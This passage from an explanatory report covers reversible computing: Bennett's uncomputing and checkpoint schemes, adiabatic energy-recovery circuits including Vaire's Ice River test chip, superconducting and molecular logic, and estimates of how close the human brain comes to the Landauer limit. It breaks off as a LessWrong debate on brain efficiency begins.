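| Input (A, B, C) | Toffoli output | Fredkin output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
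| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

Each output column contains all eight patterns once, so each output comes from only one input. Applying either gate twice restores the original bits. If C starts at 0, the third output bit of both gates is A AND B. The Fredkin gate also keeps the number of 1s constant. Fredkin and Toffoli wanted this property because physical quantities such as energy are also conserved.

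Frank (2018) points out in *Back to the Future* that an ordinary AND can also be reversible, as long as the gate keeps its inputs and writes its result into a bit that is certain to hold 0 beforehand. A gate on a conventional chip keeps its inputs for a while, but it loses information when it overwrites whatever its output held before.

### Compute, copy, run backward

Keeping the inputs of every gate fills the memory with leftover bits. The earlier 100-billion-weight example performs 2 trillion operations per second, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that each operation erases ten bits. Keeping those bits instead would take 2.5 terabytes of fresh memory every second. Landauer knew that any gate could keep its leftover bits, but he thought this only postponed the erasure until the memory was full.

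The answer came in 1973 from Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*. The leftovers aren't random, because the machine computed them from its input, so it can also compute them away. Bennett's machine works in three stages:

1. Run the calculation forward and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. Copying is reversible, since the copy can be cancelled against the original.
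3. Run the first stage backward, which returns all the workspace to zero and leaves the input and the answer.

Suppose a machine must check whether four bits, a, b, c and d, are all 1, and in this case they are. The machine has three workspace bits, w1 to w3, and one answer bit, all starting at 0.

| Step | Action | w1 | w2 | w3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put a AND b in w1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
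| 2 | Put w1 AND c in w2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Put w2 AND d in w3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Copy w3 to the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Undo step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Undo step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Undo step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A conventional machine would take three steps and could use a single bit besides the inputs, overwriting it at each step. The reversible machine takes seven steps and uses four bits. Writing the last AND directly into the answer would cut this to five steps and three bits.

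Bennett proved that the method works for any program. If the original takes ν steps and its answer is λ symbols long, the reversible version takes 4ν + 4λ + 5 steps and stores a history of ν + 1 symbols. A 1,000-step program with a ten-symbol answer would take 4,045 steps. ν is multiplied by four because his construction splits each original step into two simpler ones and runs both forward and backward.

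### Trading memory for time

For long programs the history is a bigger problem than the extra steps. A program that runs for 10^12 steps in a memory of 10^6 symbols would need a history a million times larger than its memory.

Bennett suggested cutting the job into n segments. After each segment, the machine saves a checkpoint, a full copy of its working memory, and then runs the segment backward to clear the history. For a program with T steps and memory S, the history takes T/n and the checkpoints take nS. The total reaches its minimum of 2√(TS) when n = √(T/S). In the example, that means 1,000 segments and 2 × 10^9 symbols, a 500-fold saving. At the end, the machine runs the whole sequence backward to clear the checkpoints, which doubles the time again.

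In 1989 Bennett went further and cleared checkpoints along the way. The machine can create or clear a checkpoint only while it holds the previous one, because it has to recompute the contents from there. Take a job with four segments, whose starting point is always available:

- **Keeping every checkpoint.** Create 1, 2, 3 and 4, then clear 3, 2 and 1. This takes seven segment runs and holds four checkpoints at once.
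- **Clearing early.** Create 1 and 2, clear 1, create 3 and 4, and clear 3. To clear 2, the machine has to create 1 again, and afterwards it clears 1. This takes nine runs but never holds more than three checkpoints.

Two checkpoints would not be enough. Li and Vitányi proved in *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* that n checkpoints can reach at most segment 2^n − 1 under this rule, so two can reach only segment 3.

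Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, gives the general count. If the machine divides the job into k parts, divides each part into k again, and does this n times in all, there are k^n segments. They take (2k − 1)^n runs and n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For 64 segments:

| k | n | Segment runs | Checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 127 | 64 |
| 8 | 2 | 225 | 15 |
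| 4 | 3 | 343 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 729 | 7 |

With k = 2, memory grows only as S log₂(T/S), but time grows as S(T/S)^1.585, where 1.585 is log₂ 3. A larger k lowers the exponent, to 1.30 at k = 8, but needs more checkpoints. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) reverses this trade-off, describing the 1989 scheme as saving time by using slightly more memory.

Other methods keep memory within a constant factor of the original but take exponentially longer, which makes them useless in practice. In 2005, Vitányi still listed as an open problem whether any general method could keep both time and memory close to the original.

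A machine can also store fewer checkpoints at once if it erases some outright. By Li and Vitányi's formula, it could get through the 64 segments with four checkpoints instead of seven by erasing 15. If each segment is S steps long and the original program erased one bit per step, the original would have erased 64S bits and this version 15S.

### What still has to be erased

Bennett's machine ends with its input still in memory. If the answer determines the input, as in lossless compression, a longer, seven-stage version can remove the input by computing a second copy of it from the answer and cancelling the two. Otherwise, someone eventually has to erase the input. In either case, someone has to erase the answer once nobody needs it.

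Errors are a steadier source of heat. When noise flips a bit, the machine can correct it, but the record of which bits flipped is random, so the machine can't remove it by reversing its computation. If one bit in a million flips at each step, the record adds about 2 × 10^-5 bits of entropy per step for every bit the machine checks. Erasing that record releases heat, so a reversible computer needs reliable parts even if it can correct their errors.

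A computer may be able to clear old data from memory by erasing fewer bits than the data occupies. Li and Vitányi show that the minimum number of bits it must erase is the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the data. Clearing a million digits of π would require erasing only as many bits as a short program contains, because the machine could compute the digits again and cancel them, whereas clearing the results of a million coin tosses would require erasing about a million bits. Finding the shortest program can take exponentially long, so a practical machine would compress its old data as well as it could and erase what remained.

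Bennett found the same distinction in living cells. The enzyme that copies a gene into messenger RNA can also run backward, removing each unit of the RNA after matching it against the DNA. Cells normally destroy RNA with other enzymes that don't use the DNA. Without the DNA, each unit could be any of four, so destroying it this way takes at least kT ln 4 more energy than running the copying enzyme backward, which is the Landauer limit for two bits.

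### Running a neural network backward

Matrix multiplication is relatively easy to reverse, because a machine that still has the weights and inputs can subtract each product back out of an exact running total. The weights stay in memory anyway, so each sum leaves behind only one number, however many products went into it. If each sum in the 100-billion-weight network covers 8,000 products, a token involves 12.5 million sums. At 32 bits each, they take up 50 megabytes, compared with 250 gigabytes if every operation left ten bits behind.

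This count leaves out the bits inside each multiplier. The simplest way to clear them is to compute a product, add it to the total and uncompute the product, which doubles the multiplier's work. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (Thomsen, 2012) presents circuits that multiply by a fixed constant and leave no garbage bits, and uses reversible arithmetic to build a transform used in video compression. A trained network's weights are constants, but a chip that reuses its multipliers for many weights needs a general multiplier, and Thomsen's work on that was preliminary.

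Rounding and nonlinear functions lose information. Rounding a 16-bit sum to 4 bits discards 12 bits, and a function that sets negative values to zero gives the same output for all of them. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that records the inputs to such functions so it can work backward through trained networks, though for a purpose other than reversible computing. A reversible machine could likewise keep each sum until it had chosen the token.

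It would then copy out the token and run the whole network backward. This takes twice the arithmetic, or four times if the multipliers also clear their intermediate results on each pass. The extra memory is tiny compared with the weights, which fill 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a device generating text wouldn't need elaborate checkpoint schemes.

The unavoidable erasure is small as well. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, and erasing them releases at least 5 × 10^-20 joules. By comparison, erasing ten bits per operation would release at least 6 × 10^-9 joules per token. The machine also has to keep the KV cache during a conversation, which takes roughly 33 kilobytes per token in Kimi K2.6. It could clear the cache by running the computation backward, but erasing it would add only 8 × 10^-16 joules per token at the Landauer bound.

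Some networks are reversible by design. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes reversible residual networks, which Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂), y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁).

The input can be recovered from the output by subtraction:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁), x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂).

F and G can be any functions, including ones that lose information, because the machine computes them only in the forward direction. A similar design for recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from step to step, has to store any information dropped from the summary.

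These networks were designed to save memory in training, and they don't reduce heat on ordinary chips. Rounding can also make the subtraction inexact. At three significant digits, 0.00123 + 1.00 gives 1.00, and subtracting 1.00 leaves zero instead of 0.00123. Integer arithmetic avoids this, and *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures* (2024) aims for exact reversal in transformers. In a device that generates text, a reversible network would save some of the 50 megabytes of workspace.

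A more serious problem is that the backward pass needs the weights again. If the machine has to fetch them from memory a second time, it doubles the reads, which already take nearly all the energy when a device serves one user. Reversible arithmetic would therefore save such a device little energy unless memory reads also became much more efficient.

### Why reversible logic isn't enough

Running a reversible program on an ordinary chip saves no energy. Li and Vitányi stress that logical reversibility means only that the laws of physics don't require a computation to release heat. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, lists the reasons real computers release heat anyway, such as keeping memory stable, synchronising signals and switching quickly. A conventional chip releases its switching energy as heat whether or not a step loses information, so a reversible program with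 twice as many steps would use about twice the energy.

Thornton argues that erasure matters for circuits that recover their switching energy, though many engineers conclude that it doesn't while chips use so much more energy than the Landauer bound. To take the charge back from a wire, such a circuit has to connect it to a supply at the same voltage, and the right voltage depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the machine can't recompute the bit, it has to dump the charge, and the whole CV² becomes heat. Thornton puts this at 2 × 10^-15 joules for a gate in an older 45-nanometre technology, about 700,000 times the Landauer bound.

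Suppose a circuit loses a thousandth of CV² on each transition and recovers the rest. If one transition in a hundred also ended in an erasure, the average loss would be 11 times as high. Erasures would have to occur on fewer than about one transition in a thousand to account for less than half the loss. A fully reversible version that needed four times as many transitions would lose 0.004 CV² for each original transition, about 125 times less than a conventional chip.

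That margin is optimistic. Thornton calls a loss of one thousandth aggressive, and the calculation leaves out leakage and power-supply losses. Rodolfo Rosini, chief executive of Vaire Computing, which is developing energy-recovering chips, concedes in Works in Progress that the extra complexity of reversible logic offsets some of the savings.

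## Circuits that recover their energy

A reversible program saves energy only if the circuits running it return their charge to the power supply. Such circuits, called adiabatic or energy-recovery logic, use ordinary transistors but replace the constant supply voltage with one that rises and falls gradually.

### Charging slowly

A conventional gate loses ½CV² at each transition because it applies the full supply voltage at once. If the supply instead starts at zero and rises slowly, the conductor's voltage follows just behind it, so only a small voltage pushes the charge through the transistor. For a steady ramp that lasts a time T, through a transistor of resistance R, the loss follows in two steps:

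1. A charge CV flows in over the time T, so the current is CV/T.
2. The heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the time: (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².

Doubling the ramp time T halves the loss. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back to the supply with the same small loss. The formula holds only if T is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the conductor takes to charge when the voltage rises all at once.

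Slower is not always better, because transistors leak current the whole time. Thornton combines the losses:

energy lost ≈ (RC/T) × CV² + residue + leakage power × T.

The residue is a fixed loss that some circuit designs have at any speed. Without it, the total loss is lowest when the other two terms are equal, at T = √(RC × CV² ÷ leakage power).

Thornton's example gate in 45-nanometre technology has a capacitance of 1.7 femtofarads and runs at 1.1 volts, so a sudden transition loses about 1,030 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) gives 10,000 ohms as the top of the typical range for a transistor's resistance. Suppose the gate's transistor has that resistance and the gate leaks a nanowatt.

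| Ramp time | Resistance loss (attojoules) | Leakage loss (attojoules) | Total (attojoules) | Improvement on a sudden transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nanoseconds | 350 | 0.1 | 350 | 3 times |
| 1 nanosecond | 35 | 1 | 36 | 29 times |
| 6 nanoseconds | 5.8 | 6 | 12 | 87 times |
| 30 nanoseconds | 1.2 | 30 | 31 | 33 times |
| 1 microsecond | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

The ramp that loses the least energy here lasts about 6 nanoseconds. With a hundredth of the leakage, the best ramp would last ten times as long and lose a tenth as much energy.

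These improvements shrink in a working circuit, because energy-recovery logic charges its nodes on every clock cycle, whereas a conventional gate uses switching energy only when its value changes. If a tenth of the nodes change in each cycle, a conventional circuit loses an average of about 103 attojoules per node per cycle. The energy-recovery circuit charges and discharges every node in every cycle and loses at least 24 attojoules per node even at the best speed, so its advantage is at most fourfold instead of 87-fold. In a busy multiplier where half the nodes change each cycle, the advantage would be at most about 22-fold.

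### Circuits without sudden losses

Frank and colleagues list the conditions a circuit has to meet to lose energy only through resistance and leakage. It can't contain diodes, which always drop some voltage. It must never turn a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or turn one off while current flows through it. The supply voltage therefore has to ramp gradually and then hold steady while transistors switch.

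Most published "adiabatic" designs break at least one of these conditions. ECRL, a design that Thornton models, loses about a tenth of CV² in every cycle, however slowly it runs. A conventional gate loses CV² when it switches up and back down, so ECRL can reduce the loss by a factor of at most about ten.

Frank and colleagues' own design, S2LAL, avoids these losses but needs more hardware. It carries each bit on four wires and needs eight power supplies, each ramping at a different time. A clock cycle takes at least eight ramps. With 6-nanosecond ramps, the circuit would run at about 21 megahertz, and it would take almost 90 copies to match the throughput of one circuit running at the H100's 1.83 gigahertz. With 1-nanosecond ramps, it would take about 15.

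An erasure also breaks the conditions, so it dissipates the full CV². For the 45-nanometre gate, that is about as much energy as 175 ramps lose at the best speed. Reversible logic therefore starts to matter once a circuit recovers a substantial share of its switching energy, long before its losses approach the Landauer bound. Newer technology makes little difference. Thornton calculates that an erasure at 28 nanometres still loses about 230,000 times the bound.

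### The clock that stores the energy

These circuits usually store the recovered energy between cycles in a resonator, a coil connected to the circuit's capacitance. Energy moves back and forth between the charge on the conductors and the current in the coil, as it does between height and speed in a pendulum. Nearly as much energy enters the logic in each cycle as in a conventional chip, but most of it returns to the resonator, and the outside supply replaces only the losses.

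A resonator with a higher quality factor, Q, loses a smaller fraction of its energy each cycle. A sine-wave clock loses about 0.8 CV²/Q per cycle, while a conventional gate loses CV² when it switches up and down. Even if the logic itself loses nothing, the circuit can therefore use at most about 1.3Q times less energy than a conventional one. Coils made from a chip's ordinary wiring typically have a Q of 10 to 20. Thornton leaves the clock generator out of his energy figures, so a complete system would use more energy than he reports.

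A sine wave also lacks the flat top that Frank and colleagues' conditions require. Vaire Computing, the London company that employs Frank, designed a resonator that produces a trapezoidal wave, which has ramps and flat tops. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, found in simulations that sine waves worked about as well as trapezoidal ones for one family of circuits.

### Ice River

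Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic and a resonator on one piece of 22-nanometre silicon. Vaire expresses its results as a recovery factor, defined in its *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* as the energy the logic uses divided by the energy lost per cycle. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1, and the share of energy saved is 1 − 1/factor.

| Result | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
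|---|---|---|
| Simulation before the chip arrived | 2 | 50 percent |
| Measured on an array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44 percent |
| Measured on an adder | 1.41 | 29 percent |

The measured factors come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which attributes them to Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley. One of its headings misstates 1.77 as "177 Fold". The adder's 29 percent agrees with Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, which reports a saving of around 30 percent over a regular chip performing the same computation. In May, Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* that the older 50 percent figure came from simulating the resonator and that nobody had yet evaluated the physical chip.

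Quantum Zeitgeist dates the announcement to 9 March 2025, but Kahn described the chips as still in transit two months later. Science News puts the test in August, and AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025) lists a Vaire talk on the first results for 9 September. The later dates are more plausible, and "9 March" may be a misreading of 9/3, the American way of writing 3 September.

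All the published measurements come from Vaire. Kahn reported that test kits were on their way to potential customers and academic labs, but none of these accounts cites an independent result.

It is also unclear what the adder was compared with. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a standard square-wave driver, which suggests that the test changed the power supply but kept the same circuit. An ordinary adder needs fewer transistors than a reversible one, so it might use less energy than the reversible adder did with either supply. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the logic on the first chip was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the second would aim for competitive performance, power and area. The first chip therefore shows that a resonator on a chip can recover more energy than it wastes, but not that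 a reversible processor would beat a conventional one.

A complete processor would also need memory, control logic and a way to distribute the ramped clock. Vaire distributes the clock through passive wiring because the amplifiers in an ordinary clock network would waste the recovered energy. However, passive wiring weakens and distorts the wave over long distances. Kahn notes that extra components and longer circuit paths can reduce the energy savings, as happened with MIT's prototypes in the 1990s.

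Vaire aims to build an AI processor approaching 4,000 times better energy efficiency, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) puts that 10 to 15 years away. Reaching that goal through energy recovery alone would require a resonator with a Q in the thousands and a loss of 0.025 percent of the energy in each cycle, compared with 71 percent in the adder. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described the company's component as promising but in need of further demonstrations.

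### Slower and wider

The most common objection is speed. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic computing is a slow process, and that packing in more chips to compensate raises the cost. Developers accept that the circuits are slow and propose using more of them. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. By the ramp formula, it halves the energy lost per operation. Power falls to a quarter because there are also half as many operations per second, so two half-speed chips do the same work as one full-speed chip for half the power.

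Leakage limits how much energy slower ramps can save, because every added chip leaks. Frank and colleagues propose a manufacturing process designed to minimise leakage, but it could also make the transistors slower. Each tenfold energy saving from slower ramps still takes about ten times as much silicon. AI can use the extra silicon better than most software because its matrix multiplications split easily across many circuits. Rosini told Kahn that Vaire's main innovation was to apply the technique to graphics processors, whereas earlier projects had tried to match general-purpose ones.

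A personal device could do its arithmetic slowly. Generating ten tokens per second with Mistral Large 4 takes about 10^12 operations per second, roughly one 35,000th of Rubin's peak 4-bit speed, so a small chip could keep up even with a clock a hundred times slower. But arithmetic accounts for only about 1 percent of such a device's energy, so slowing it down would save little. In a data centre, batching makes arithmetic a larger share of the energy, but using slow chips would mean buying many more of them.

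Energy recovery would help a personal device more if it also worked on the wires that carry weights from memory. Ice River's capacitor array, which gave the better test result, resembles such a wire more than the adder does. But long wires have more resistance, so they need slower ramps.

The lack of design software is an easier problem to solve. Engineers usually lay out adiabatic circuits by hand, and Thornton found no tool that converted ordinary circuits into reversible ones mainly to save energy. His program, RENESIS, does this for eight circuit families and checks each change against the original design. On circuits held back for testing, its optional improvements helped in 15 of 19 cases, and the typical result used 9 percent less energy than the program's default output. This comparison doesn't measure the saving over a conventional chip.

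Energy recovery might take silicon past the conventional ceiling, depending on which estimate of that ceiling is right. DeBenedictis (2025), in *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors*, estimates that energy-recovering circuits can recycle about 90 percent of their energy at around 1 gigahertz, excluding the clock supply. That is a tenfold saving, which would fall to fivefold if uncomputing doubled the number of transitions. A fivefold saving would raise Frank and Edwards's practical limit of 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule at 8 bits to about 1.8 × 10^14. Ho and colleagues' ceiling, scaled to 8 bits, is 1.2 × 10^15, so by their estimate conventional chips could eventually do better without recovering any energy.

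Combining the two approaches would be difficult because Ho and colleagues rely on very low voltages, while S2LAL needs a supply of at least about twice the voltage at which its transistors turn on.

### Superconducting clocks and logic

DeBenedictis counts about a dozen projects that have made adiabatic test chips since the early 1990s. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), he suggests the field may be stuck in an "infinite loop", in which each new team treats the known objections as acceptable risks and reaches the same milestone as the last. He thinks the main obstacle was coil quality. Still, he told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

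DeBenedictis proposes to solve this by making the coils from a superconductor, which carries current with almost no resistance. An ordinary coil stores energy in a magnetic field that needs empty space around it. In certain thin superconducting films, most of the energy is instead in the motion of the charge carriers, so the coils can lie flat and close together in a layer directly above the logic. He has simulated, but not built, four such coils driving a small reversible circuit, with an outside source replacing the lost energy.

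Current films work at about 4 kelvin. One layer would be enough for a chip such as Horse Ridge, which controls quantum computers at that temperature and draws up to 165 milliwatts. A chip like NVIDIA's B200 would need a stack of hundreds of layers, which nobody can yet manufacture.

For computers that don't otherwise need to be cold, refrigeration can cancel the saving. DeBenedictis suggests that a 14-watt chip could run at 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt when cold, which cuts its switching power to about 2.2 watts. Recycling 90 percent of that would leave 0.22 watts of heat. Even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a 300-kelvin room, so the total would be about 17 watts, more than the original chip drew. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the same calculation gives about 0.9 watts. Superconducting coils that work at that temperature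 exist, and DeBenedictis regards them as a future option.

Superconductors can also do the computing, as in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic, which replaces transistors with Josephson junctions (two superconductors separated by a thin barrier). Laboratories have made small working circuits with it, and Thornton found that it had the best-developed open design tools of any adiabatic technology.

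A related memory device stores a bit in a single superconducting whirlpool of current. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports that flipping the bit at −269 °C takes an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. The researchers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but that figure leaves out refrigeration. Large helium refrigerators need roughly 250 joules for each joule they remove at this temperature, which would reduce the advantage to about 4,000-fold. Small laboratory coolers need several thousand joules, which would reduce it to a few hundredfold, and their compressors weigh around 100 kilograms. A pocket-sized device would need superconductors that work at much higher temperatures.

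### Mechanical logic at molecular scale

Computers can also be built from moving parts, which don't leak current. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a computer made of molecular rods that slide in channels. Each rod has knobs along its length, and a knob in the right position blocks a crossing rod, much as one transistor controls the current through another. Springs return most of the energy used to move the rods. The friction loss per stroke falls as the rods move more slowly, just as the resistance loss falls with a longer ramp. Drexler estimated that a gate could lose less than 10^-21 joules per switch, about a third of the Landauer bound. A loss that small is possible only if the step is logically reversible.

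Ralph Merkle and colleagues published a simpler design in 2018 that uses only stiff links and rotary joints. A basic unit called a lock lets either of two links move but not both, and combinations of locks and levers can perform any logical operation. Because no surfaces slide past each other, a molecular version could have very little friction, and their simulations suggested that it would use far less energy than electronic computers.

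Both molecular computers have been designed and simulated but not built. Building one would require placing atoms precisely in large, rigid structures, which no existing manufacturing process can do at the scale of a computer.

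## How close the human brain is to physical limits

The human brain computes with molecular parts and runs on about 20 watts. A machine that did the same computation could use much less power, perhaps a small fraction of a watt, only if the brain is far from the physical limits. Published estimates of the gap range from a factor of 1.3 to 100 million, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count as the brain's work and which limit to compare it with.

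### Power, synapses and firing rates

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which send spikes down long fibres called axons. Each axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where a spike can release chemicals called neurotransmitters. These raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which corresponds to a weight in an artificial network.

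Most estimates put the number of synapses in the human brain between 10^14 and 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Nobody has an exact count because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

Firing rates are uncertain too. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron, based mostly on energy budgets. Some older estimates assumed 100. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and put the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

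Jamadar's research group reviewed studies of glucose use and blood flow and found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 percent more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). The difference is roughly one watt. The brain can't do the work without the other 20 watts, so dividing its work by the extra watt alone would overstate its efficiency about twentyfold.

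### Energy per synaptic event

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Olin-Ammentorp estimates how many the brain handles per joule from its power, its synapse count and an average rate of 0.7 spikes per second:

10^14 synapses × 0.7 events per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 × 10^12 events per joule.

With 10^15 synapses, the brain performs 3.5 × 10^13 synaptic events per joule. Across the range of estimates, each event takes 29 to 290 femtojoules, or 10 to 100 million times the Landauer bound at body temperature. Carlsmith's wider range of firing rates gives 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^13 events per joule.

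Research on insects gives similar costs. *Brain activity and cognition* cites an estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that one bit of visual information costs a blowfly about 5 × 10^-14 joules, some 17 million times the Landauer bound. The paper equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use, but that many molecules would release only about 10^-15 joules. Even the lower figure is several hundred thousand times the bound.

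Much of the cortex's energy goes into moving signals. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that cortical computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. The split depends on how they define computation. Even the 0.1 watts is far above the physical minimum, since they find that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the ideal energy per bit.

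Each synapse in the brain stores its own weight, so only spikes have to travel. The brain would use even more energy on communication if it had to fetch its weights from a separate memory, as chips do.

### How many operations would match a brain

Converting synaptic events into operations takes a theory of what a synapse does. Carlsmith's main method, which he calls mechanistic, estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signals closely enough to reproduce what it can do:

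1. Between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, handle 10^13 to 10^15 events per second.
2. Each event takes between 1 and 100 operations to model.
3. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

The low figure of one operation per event treats a spike as all-or-nothing, so a model of the synapse only has to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying. If neurons instead encode numbers in their firing rates, several spikes represent one number, and each event may do less computation than one multiply-accumulate.

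Synapses also do more than a single addition captures. The effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for that alone. Neurotransmitter release is partly random, and synapses change strength as the brain learns. Carlsmith's figure of 100 operations leaves some room for these effects. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, while other work suggests that some have only two distinguishable strengths.

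Calculating when neurons fire may take as much arithmetic as simulating the synapses. A simple model that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second for each neuron, because it updates every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives. For 100 billion neurons, the total is about 10^15 operations per second. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, would take about 10^17 for the whole brain. Some artificial networks trained to imitate single neurons take 10^7 to 10^10 operations per second each, or 10^18 to 10^21 for a whole brain.

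Carlsmith checks this range against other methods. The functional method starts with the computing power needed to do the job of a part of the brain that computers can already match, then scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second, which he scaled to 10^14 for the brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. The research project AI Impacts instead compared how fast brains and computers move data internally and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, which Carlsmith hasn't vetted.

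He concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, though a machine may not need that many. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only a steel one to study. Working out how many bricks would do the steel's job gives a sufficient number, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

The neuroscientific evidence for all of these figures is weak. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe every part of it, but the methods failed to explain how it processes information.

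### Capping the brain with the Landauer bound

We can use physics to limit these estimates without knowing what synapses do. The brain uses 20 watts, and erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, so the brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. At ten erasures per operation, the figure Davidson and colleagues used for 8-bit arithmetic, that allows about 7 × 10^20 operations per second. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second.

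David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Carlsmith that he accepted the division as a first-pass upper bound, but that a rigorous version would require a large research project (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, 2020). The Landauer bound applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation. The brain takes in new inputs continuously and does many computations at once, while its total entropy stays roughly steady, so it is hard to say where the drops occur. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, and it exchanges heat with more than one reservoir.

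Wolpert expects the cap to be far too high, because a neuron uses elaborate machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, operate within a factor of about a hundred of the bound, and he expects neurons to be much less efficient. He adds that a computer simulating the brain's chemistry step by step might need extra operations, because some processes that molecules carry out easily are hard to reproduce in silicon. The cap is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a detailed simulation would need.

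Wolpert also doubts that reversible computing can get below the bound, because a machine has to erase everything it stored before it can be reused. Bennett's method of running the computation backward largely answers this objection.

The energy a spike uses limits how many bits it could process but doesn't show that the brain uses that many, although some researchers treat the limit as evidence of how much information the brain handles. *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (Street, 2020) calculates that a single spike can process up to about 3.4 × 10^11 bits, whereas the usual view gives it at most one. Dividing energy by the Landauer limit in this way would give a huge number for any wasteful signal.

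*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain at 79 percent of the best possible efficiency. The paper counts each new stretch of a neuron's voltage waveform as an erasure of the previous one, which gives a Landauer minimum of up to 2.37 watts, compared with about 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. That minimum corresponds to 8 × 10^20 erased bits per second, or one to ten million for every synaptic event in Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. Since a synapse stores perhaps five bits, nearly all of the erased bits would have to be details of the waveform that no other neuron can detect. The paper describes the limit as a rough reference.

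### A million times, or ten

The most detailed public argument about the gap took place on the internet forum LessWrong and was about how far AI could surpass people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave enormous room for improvement. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size, so AI would match the brain only near the end of progress in conventional chips.

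Cannell's case has three parts:

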